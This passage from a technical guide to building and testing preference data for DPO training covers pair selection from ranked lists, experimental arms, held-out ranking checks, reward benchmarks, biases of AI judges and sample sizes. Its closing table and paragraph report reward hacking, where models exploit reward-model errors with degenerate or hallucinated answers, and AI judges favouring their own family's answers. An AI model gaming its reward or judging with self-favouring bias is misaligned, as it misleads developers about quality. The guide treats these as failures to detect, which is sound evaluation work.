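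The case against very narrow gaps is stronger. Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, divided UltraFeedback into three groups by score gap and trained on 5,000 pairs from each. Performance fell steadily from the widest gaps to the narrowest. About half of the dataset's pairs have a gap below 1 point. One cause they discuss is likelihood displacement, in which training lowers the probability of both responses. The DPO loss depends only on the difference between the two implicit rewards, so the loss can fall while the chosen response becomes less likely, as long as the rejected one drops faster. The risk is higher when the two responses share most of their wording.

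Pang and colleagues run DPO on the wider pairs, then use supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses from pairs with a gap below 0.5. This combination beat plain DPO on three benchmarks. Supervised fine-tuning makes sense when both responses are good, because the model can learn to imitate one without being trained to avoid the other.

Developers should also check whether one source wrote nearly all the chosen or nearly all the rejected responses, which is easy to do. He et al. mixed responses from the model in training with responses from other models. When each source supplied both chosen and rejected responses, the trained model averaged 29.4 on three benchmarks. The average was 23.4 when the chosen response always came from the model itself and 15.9 when it always came from another model, slightly below the model's 16.9 before training. The researchers suspect that the model learns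 to recognize a response's source instead of its quality. But Pan et al. got good results with a similar arrangement, in which the model in training wrote all the rejected responses, so the drop isn't inevitable.

### A–D, A–C or A–B

All three pairs in the running example have the same chosen response, which scored 9, so each pair meets the most important condition.

A–D is the best default for a list this short. The advice to avoid the lowest response comes from lists of dozens or hundreds, where the lowest can be an outlier. In a list of four, no response can lie more than 1.73 standard deviations below the mean, and D, at about 1.7, is close to that limit. A fault that affects 1 percent of a model's responses appears in only about 4 percent of lists of four, so D probably shows a fairly common weakness of the model. In Pan and colleagues' experiment, pairing the best of five responses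 with the worst beat pairing it with the others by 2 to 3 points.

A–C is better if D is broken in a way that the model's own responses rarely are, or if a much weaker model wrote it. Its gap of 2 is in the range that He and colleagues recommend. Once the model has learned the rough order, A–C also has nearly twice the gradient weight of A–D. But training on A–C makes C less likely, although C scored a 7. Reading a few dozen of the lowest-scoring responses is a quick way to decide which pair suits a dataset. If most are ordinary bad answers, A–D is fine. If many are cut off, repetitive or in the wrong language, A–C is safer.

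A–B is the weakest choice. It has the largest gradient weight of the three but the least reliable label, and training on it makes a response that scored 8 less likely. Fine-tuning on A alone would avoid lowering that response's probability. The case against A–B is probably even stronger with human scores, because people judge close pairs less consistently than a reward model does.

### When two or three pairs are worth their cost

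Using A–D, A–C and A–B as separate examples means processing six responses, or four if the pairs share a batch, instead of two for A–D alone. It also repeats A, which can lead to overfitting. *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards* (2026) limits both problems by keeping at most four pairs per prompt, those with the widest gaps, and using each response at most twice.

Whether extra pairs are worthwhile depends mostly on how long a list takes to produce. Reading four responses takes a person minutes, while an extra pair takes about 0.6 seconds on one processor at the training speeds that Tang and Feng reported. Throwing away two-thirds of a human judgment to save that time makes little sense. When a model does the scoring, new lists are quick to produce, and a developer with a fixed amount of training compute can use one pair from each of three prompts instead of three pairs from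 one prompt. None of these studies compared those two options.

Extra pairs also make sense when good prompts or good answers are scarce. In *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026), nearly every prompt had only one accepted response, and human experts wrote most of these. Pairing each accepted response with several rejected ones turned 2,243 prompts into 5,386 pairs. Because experts wrote the accepted response in 91 percent of those pairs, a model could learn to recognize the experts' style rather than the reasons for their choices.

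The number of useful pairs is limited. *DynamicPO* (2026), on recommender systems, compared one preferred item with different numbers of rejected ones. One of the methods it tested scored 0.692 with five rejected items, about the same with eight, and 0.665 with nineteen. The researchers attribute the fall to rejected items that the model could already tell apart from the preferred one, which outweighed the few that were harder to distinguish. A list of four is too short for this to be a serious problem.

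If a developer can train on only two pairs, A–D and A–C give the best response the most influence. *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) supports keeping the best response in every pair, because pairs without it can push a middling response up in one comparison and down in the next. A–C and B–D would instead use every response once, with both chosen responses scoring at least 8 and both gaps at least 2. However, training would push C, which scored 7, down as strongly as D, which scored 2.

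## Testing whether the extra judgments helped

A developer who has complete human rankings can test whether the judgments about B and C are worth using. The developer trains copies of one model on the same lists, giving each copy a different part of what the raters recorded. Each copy is one arm of the experiment.

Every arm uses the same rankings, so differences between arms can't come from who did the judging. The test therefore measures the value of keeping judgments that raters have already made. To compare asking for full rankings with asking only for the best and worst responses, developers would have to assign raters to the two tasks at random.

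### The arms

For the list with scores 9, 8, 7 and 2, the arms and the most useful comparisons are as follows.

| Arm | What it uses | Compare with | What the difference shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme pair | A over D | Random pair | Effect of choosing pairs by rank |
| Random pair | One of the six pairs, drawn before looking at the ranking | All pairs | Effect of more comparisons |
| All pairs | Six pairs in one batch | Extreme pair | Effect of adding B and C |
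| Top 2 | A first, B second | Full ranking | Value of the order of C and D |
| Full ranking | A, B, C, D, with the Plackett-Luce loss | All pairs | Effect of the loss, given the same judgments |
| Scores | 9, 8, 7 and 2 | Same loss, evenly spaced scores | Value of the spacing |

Two of these comparisons need an extra control. The preferred response always scores 9 in the extreme pair but averages 8.3 in random pairs. The quality of the preferred response matters a lot in DPO. Adding an arm that pairs A with a random other response removes this difference.

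Adding B and C also gives the model more text to learn from, whether or not the rater ordered them well. A useful control keeps A first and D last but shuffles B and C. If a model trained on the shuffled rankings does as well as one trained on the real rankings, the rater's order for the middle two added nothing.

### Equal work and separate tuning

The arms that use whole lists process four responses per prompt, and the pair arms process two. To use the same amount of computing, the pair arms should make two passes over the data for each pass by the others. A second pass can cause overfitting, so developers should also save the model after the first pass and keep whichever version does better on validation prompts. Giving the pair arms twice as many lists would also equalize the computing, but it would double the raters' work.

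Experiments by Zhao and colleagues showed that a value of β that suits one loss can hurt another's performance, so each arm needs its own search over β and the learning rate. Testing four values of β with three learning rates takes 12 runs per arm, or 72 for six arms. At the training speeds that Tang and Feng report, 72 runs on 10,000 lists would take about a day and a half on seven processors. If each response is 200 tokens long, raters would need about 500 hours just to read those lists.

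### Checks on held-out rankings

Before generating any text, developers can learn a lot by comparing a model's rewards, explicit or implicit, with human rankings for prompts the model hasn't seen.

Several people should rank each of these lists, because annotators often disagree. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Reward Models*, examined datasets in which several annotators had judged the same material. In HelpSteer2, the helpfulness ratings for 43 percent of responses spanned at least 2 points on a scale from 0 to 4. In MultiPref, annotators took opposite sides on 46 percent of pairs.

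The most complete measure is the average Plackett-Luce loss on the held-out rankings. Suppose the true strengths are 8, 4, 2 and 1, and training on extreme pairs has inflated them to about 49, 9, 2.5 and 1.

| Strengths used for prediction | Average loss |
|---|---|
| All equal (guessing) | 3.18 |
| Inflated | 2.95 |
| Inflated, then rescaled | 2.61 |
| True | 2.60 |

The inflated strengths are in the right order but lose most of the advantage over guessing. Multiplying all the rewards by 0.55 recovers almost all of that advantage. Developers should report the loss both before and after fitting one scale factor per arm on separate lists. The rescaled loss is the fairer test of what an arm has learned, since tuning β can correct the scale.

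Rank correlation measures only the order of the responses, so it ignores the size of the gaps between them. When raters are noisy, even a perfect model would score well below 1. With these strengths, its ranking would have an average Kendall's tau of 0.50 with one person's ranking, and two people's rankings would have a tau of only 0.28 with each other.

Accuracy on middle pairs should be reported separately, because it is the most important result here and an average over all pairs can hide it. A perfect model would agree with a new rater on A and D 89 percent of the time, but on B and C only 67 percent. One person's ranking should decide which pairs count as middle or extreme, and another person's should serve as the answer key. Using the same ranking for both makes extreme pairs look too easy, because among rankings that put A and D at the two ends, A comes first 98 percent of the time.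 If two arms disagree on 15 percent of middle pairs, about 2,900 lists give an 80 percent chance of detecting a 2-point difference in accuracy.

Calibration shows whether the reward gaps are the right size. If a model gives one response an 85 percent chance of winning, raters should prefer it about 85 percent of the time. In the example, a model with the inflated strengths would give A an 85 percent chance of beating B, and C a 71 percent chance of beating D. The true figure is 67 percent for both. No single scale factor can correct both errors, so developers should check calibration separately near the top and bottom of the lists.

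### Benchmarks with more than two responses

Public benchmarks can supplement a developer's own rankings, but the best-known one mainly tests whether a reward model can identify the best response. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,865 prompts, about 70 percent of them unpublished questions from real users. In five of its six domains (factuality, precise instructions, mathematics, safety and staying on topic), a reward model has to score one right response above three wrong ones. The benchmark doesn't rank the wrong responses in these domains, so a model trained only to recognize the best response could do as well as one trained on full rankings.

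The sixth domain, Ties, also tests the size of reward gaps. Its questions, such as "Name a colour of the rainbow", each have several right answers. A model gets credit for scoring every right answer above every wrong one, and for scoring the right answers closer to each other than to any wrong one.

The best model at publication, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, averaged 84.1 percent over the six domains but only 66.3 percent on precise instructions. *Skill-RM* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reached 85.0 percent with a language model that uses checklists and tools when judging, and 86.0 percent when the model also had material specific to each example. Scores from *RM-OPD* (2026) are not comparable with these because it splits each set of four responses into three pairs, which raises the score for guessing from 25 to 50 percent.

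Malik and colleagues also tested whether the benchmark predicts practical results. Across 113 reward models, its scores correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the answers each model picked from 16 candidates. The scores predicted the results of reinforcement learning much less well. Reward models with scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good language models, and some high-scoring ones did badly because they came from a different starting model than the language model they were training. In a test of the six arms, each reward model should therefore start from the same SFT model as the language model it will train.

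Reward models look worse on benchmarks that test the whole order. For *IF-RewardBench*, Wen, Niu and colleagues (2026) had people check about seven responses to each of 842 instructions against every requirement in the instruction. As in POLPO, one response ranks above another only if it does better on some requirement and worse on none. Human judges reached a tau of 0.755 and Gemini-3-Pro 0.609, but every dedicated reward model scored below 0.2. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which Tang and Feng used to rank their training lists, scored 0.133. This may partly explain why deeper rankings helped so little in their experiments, although following instructions is only one aspect of quality.

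Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *DeepResearch RewardBench*, compared how well models pick the best of four long research reports with how well they rank all four. Gemini-2.5-Flash picked the best in 81 percent of cases but got the full order right in only 31 percent. Qwen3-235B-Instruct was about as good at picking the best (79 percent) and much better at the full order (61 percent). The benchmark has only 33 such lists, so each one changes a score by about 3 percentage points, but the difference in ordering is still large.

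On a video benchmark in *You Only Judge Once* (2026), one reward model ordered 74 percent of pairs correctly but picked the best of four responses 49 percent of the time. *RMGAP* (2026) adds a consistency check that developers can easily copy. It rewords the prompt and measures whether the model still ranks the four responses in the same order.

### Comparing the trained models' answers

Evaluators can mistake longer answers for better ones, and Tang and Feng's best method lost most of its lead over DPO after length control. Developers should report win rates with and without length control, along with the average answer length. They can also look separately at prompts where the two answers differ in length by less than 10 percent, the limit that Liu, Zhong and colleagues set for the reports in their benchmark.

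The order in which AI judges see the answers can also change their verdicts. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had models from four open-weight families judge pairs of answers in both orders, and 55 percent of the verdicts reversed. Newer judges may be more consistent, but developers can check their own by running every comparison in both orders.

The judges in that study also gave answers from their own model family 6.7 points more support than judges from other families did. That difference is larger than eight of the nine gaps between neighbouring models in a top ten from AlpacaEval 2. This bias matters less when all the arms start from the same model, because a preference for that model's family should help them about equally.

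A judge that resembles the labelling model is a more serious problem. Full rankings contain more of the labelling model's preferences than extreme pairs do, so a judge with similar preferences may favour the model trained on full rankings even if people wouldn't. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how much judges favour models trained on data from a model related to the judge. The bias was 23.6 percent when the related model had written the training text and 5.2 percent when it had only supplied preference labels for DPO. Near a 50 percent win rate, a 5.2 percent bias means that the win rates given by the related and unrelated judges differ by about 5 points for the same model.

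Hiding the models' names does little to stop judges from favouring their own answers. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) reports that judges of medical answers ranked their own higher than outside judges did, whether or not they could see who had written them. A judge unrelated to the labelling model is safer, and having people judge a sample of the same pairs shows whether the model's judgments can replace human ones.

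### How many prompts and runs

In a direct match between two arms, each prompt produces a win or a loss. The number of prompts needed for an 80 percent chance of detecting a departure d from a 50 percent win rate, at the usual 5 percent significance level, is

(1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25 / d².

When the two arms are compared head to head, the 805 prompts of AlpacaEval 2 are enough to detect a departure of about 5 points from a 50% win rate. Detecting a 2-point departure takes about 4,900 prompts. If each arm is instead compared with the same third model, both win rates contain sampling error, and 805 prompts are enough to detect only a difference of about 7 points when those errors are unrelated. Using the same prompts for both arms usually makes the errors similar, so smaller differences can be detected.

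An imperfect judge makes real differences harder to detect. Suppose the judge agrees with people on 70 percent of pairs and its mistakes don't favour either arm. A 5-point lead among people then shrinks to 2 points in the judge's verdicts, so detecting it takes 4,900 prompts instead of about 800. Counting reversed verdicts as ties also increases the number of prompts needed. If 55 percent of pairs become ties, detecting a 5-point lead among the rest takes about 1,800 prompts in total.

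Testing on more prompts can't reduce the variation between training runs. If runs of one arm with different seeds typically differ from their average by 1 point, detecting a 2-point difference between arms takes about four runs per arm, even with unlimited prompts. Six arms also allow 15 comparisons, some of which may look significant by chance, so developers should choose the important ones beforehand. With five planned comparisons and a stricter significance threshold of 1 percent, detecting a 2-point difference takes about 7,300 prompts.

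### How the published comparisons measure up

Machines ranked nearly all the lists in the published experiments on written answers. The main exception is one small LiPO experiment that used lists ranked by volunteers. The experiments on film recommendations and image generation also used human judgments, but not rankings of several long answers to the same question.

Few comparisons trained both arms on the same amount of text. The whole-list arm processed two and a half times as many responses per prompt as the extreme-pair arm in Tang and Feng's main experiment, and four times as many in Zhao and colleagues' main experiment. Tuning was also sometimes incomplete. For the extreme pair, the best β that Zhao and colleagues tried was the lowest, so an even lower value might have worked better.

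Haldar and colleagues used five seeds, and Pan and colleagues averaged three runs, but Afsharrad and colleagues and Tsai and colleagues relied on single runs. Human evaluation was rare and usually small. Zhao and colleagues averaged 100 comparisons per match-up, which is enough to reliably detect only a lead of about 14 points or more.

Some evaluations measure knowledge and reasoning rather than preferences. *Listwise Direct Preference Optimization with Multi-Dimensional Preference Mixing* (2025) reports that a listwise loss raised a small Llama model's average accuracy from 43.7 to 46.2 percent on six multiple-choice tests, including MMLU and HellaSwag. This gain doesn't show that people would prefer the model's answers.

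None of these experiments combined human rankings of long answers with equal processing, separate tuning and several seeds. Their results are useful for choosing a loss for machine-ranked lists, but they can't show whether human judgments about the middle responses are worth using.

### Signs of a failed run

Some problems show up in the training logs or in a small sample of answers, before a developer pays for a full evaluation.

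| Sign | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Accuracy rises on extreme pairs in training but not on held-out middle pairs | The model has learned to spot bad responses, not to compare good ones |
| Loss falls on training rankings but rises on held-out ones | Overfitting, often from too many passes over the same responses |
| Shuffling B and C makes no difference | The middle order is mostly noise, or the loss barely uses it |
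| Preferred and rejected responses both become less probable | Likelihood displacement |
| The raw win rate rises with answer length, but the length-controlled rate doesn't | The model has mainly learned to write more |
| The best β or learning rate is the highest or lowest tried | The search was too narrow |
| The gain disappears with an unrelated judge | The model has learned the labeller's tastes |
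| Reward keeps rising while answers get worse | The model is exploiting errors in the reward model |

Reading a few dozen answers is often the quickest way to catch a reward model's errors. In *You Only Judge Once*, one training run produced a model that answered every input with repeated exclamation marks. Another run raised the hallucination rate from 39.6 to 52.1 percent. That kind of error is harder to notice without checking the answers against the facts.
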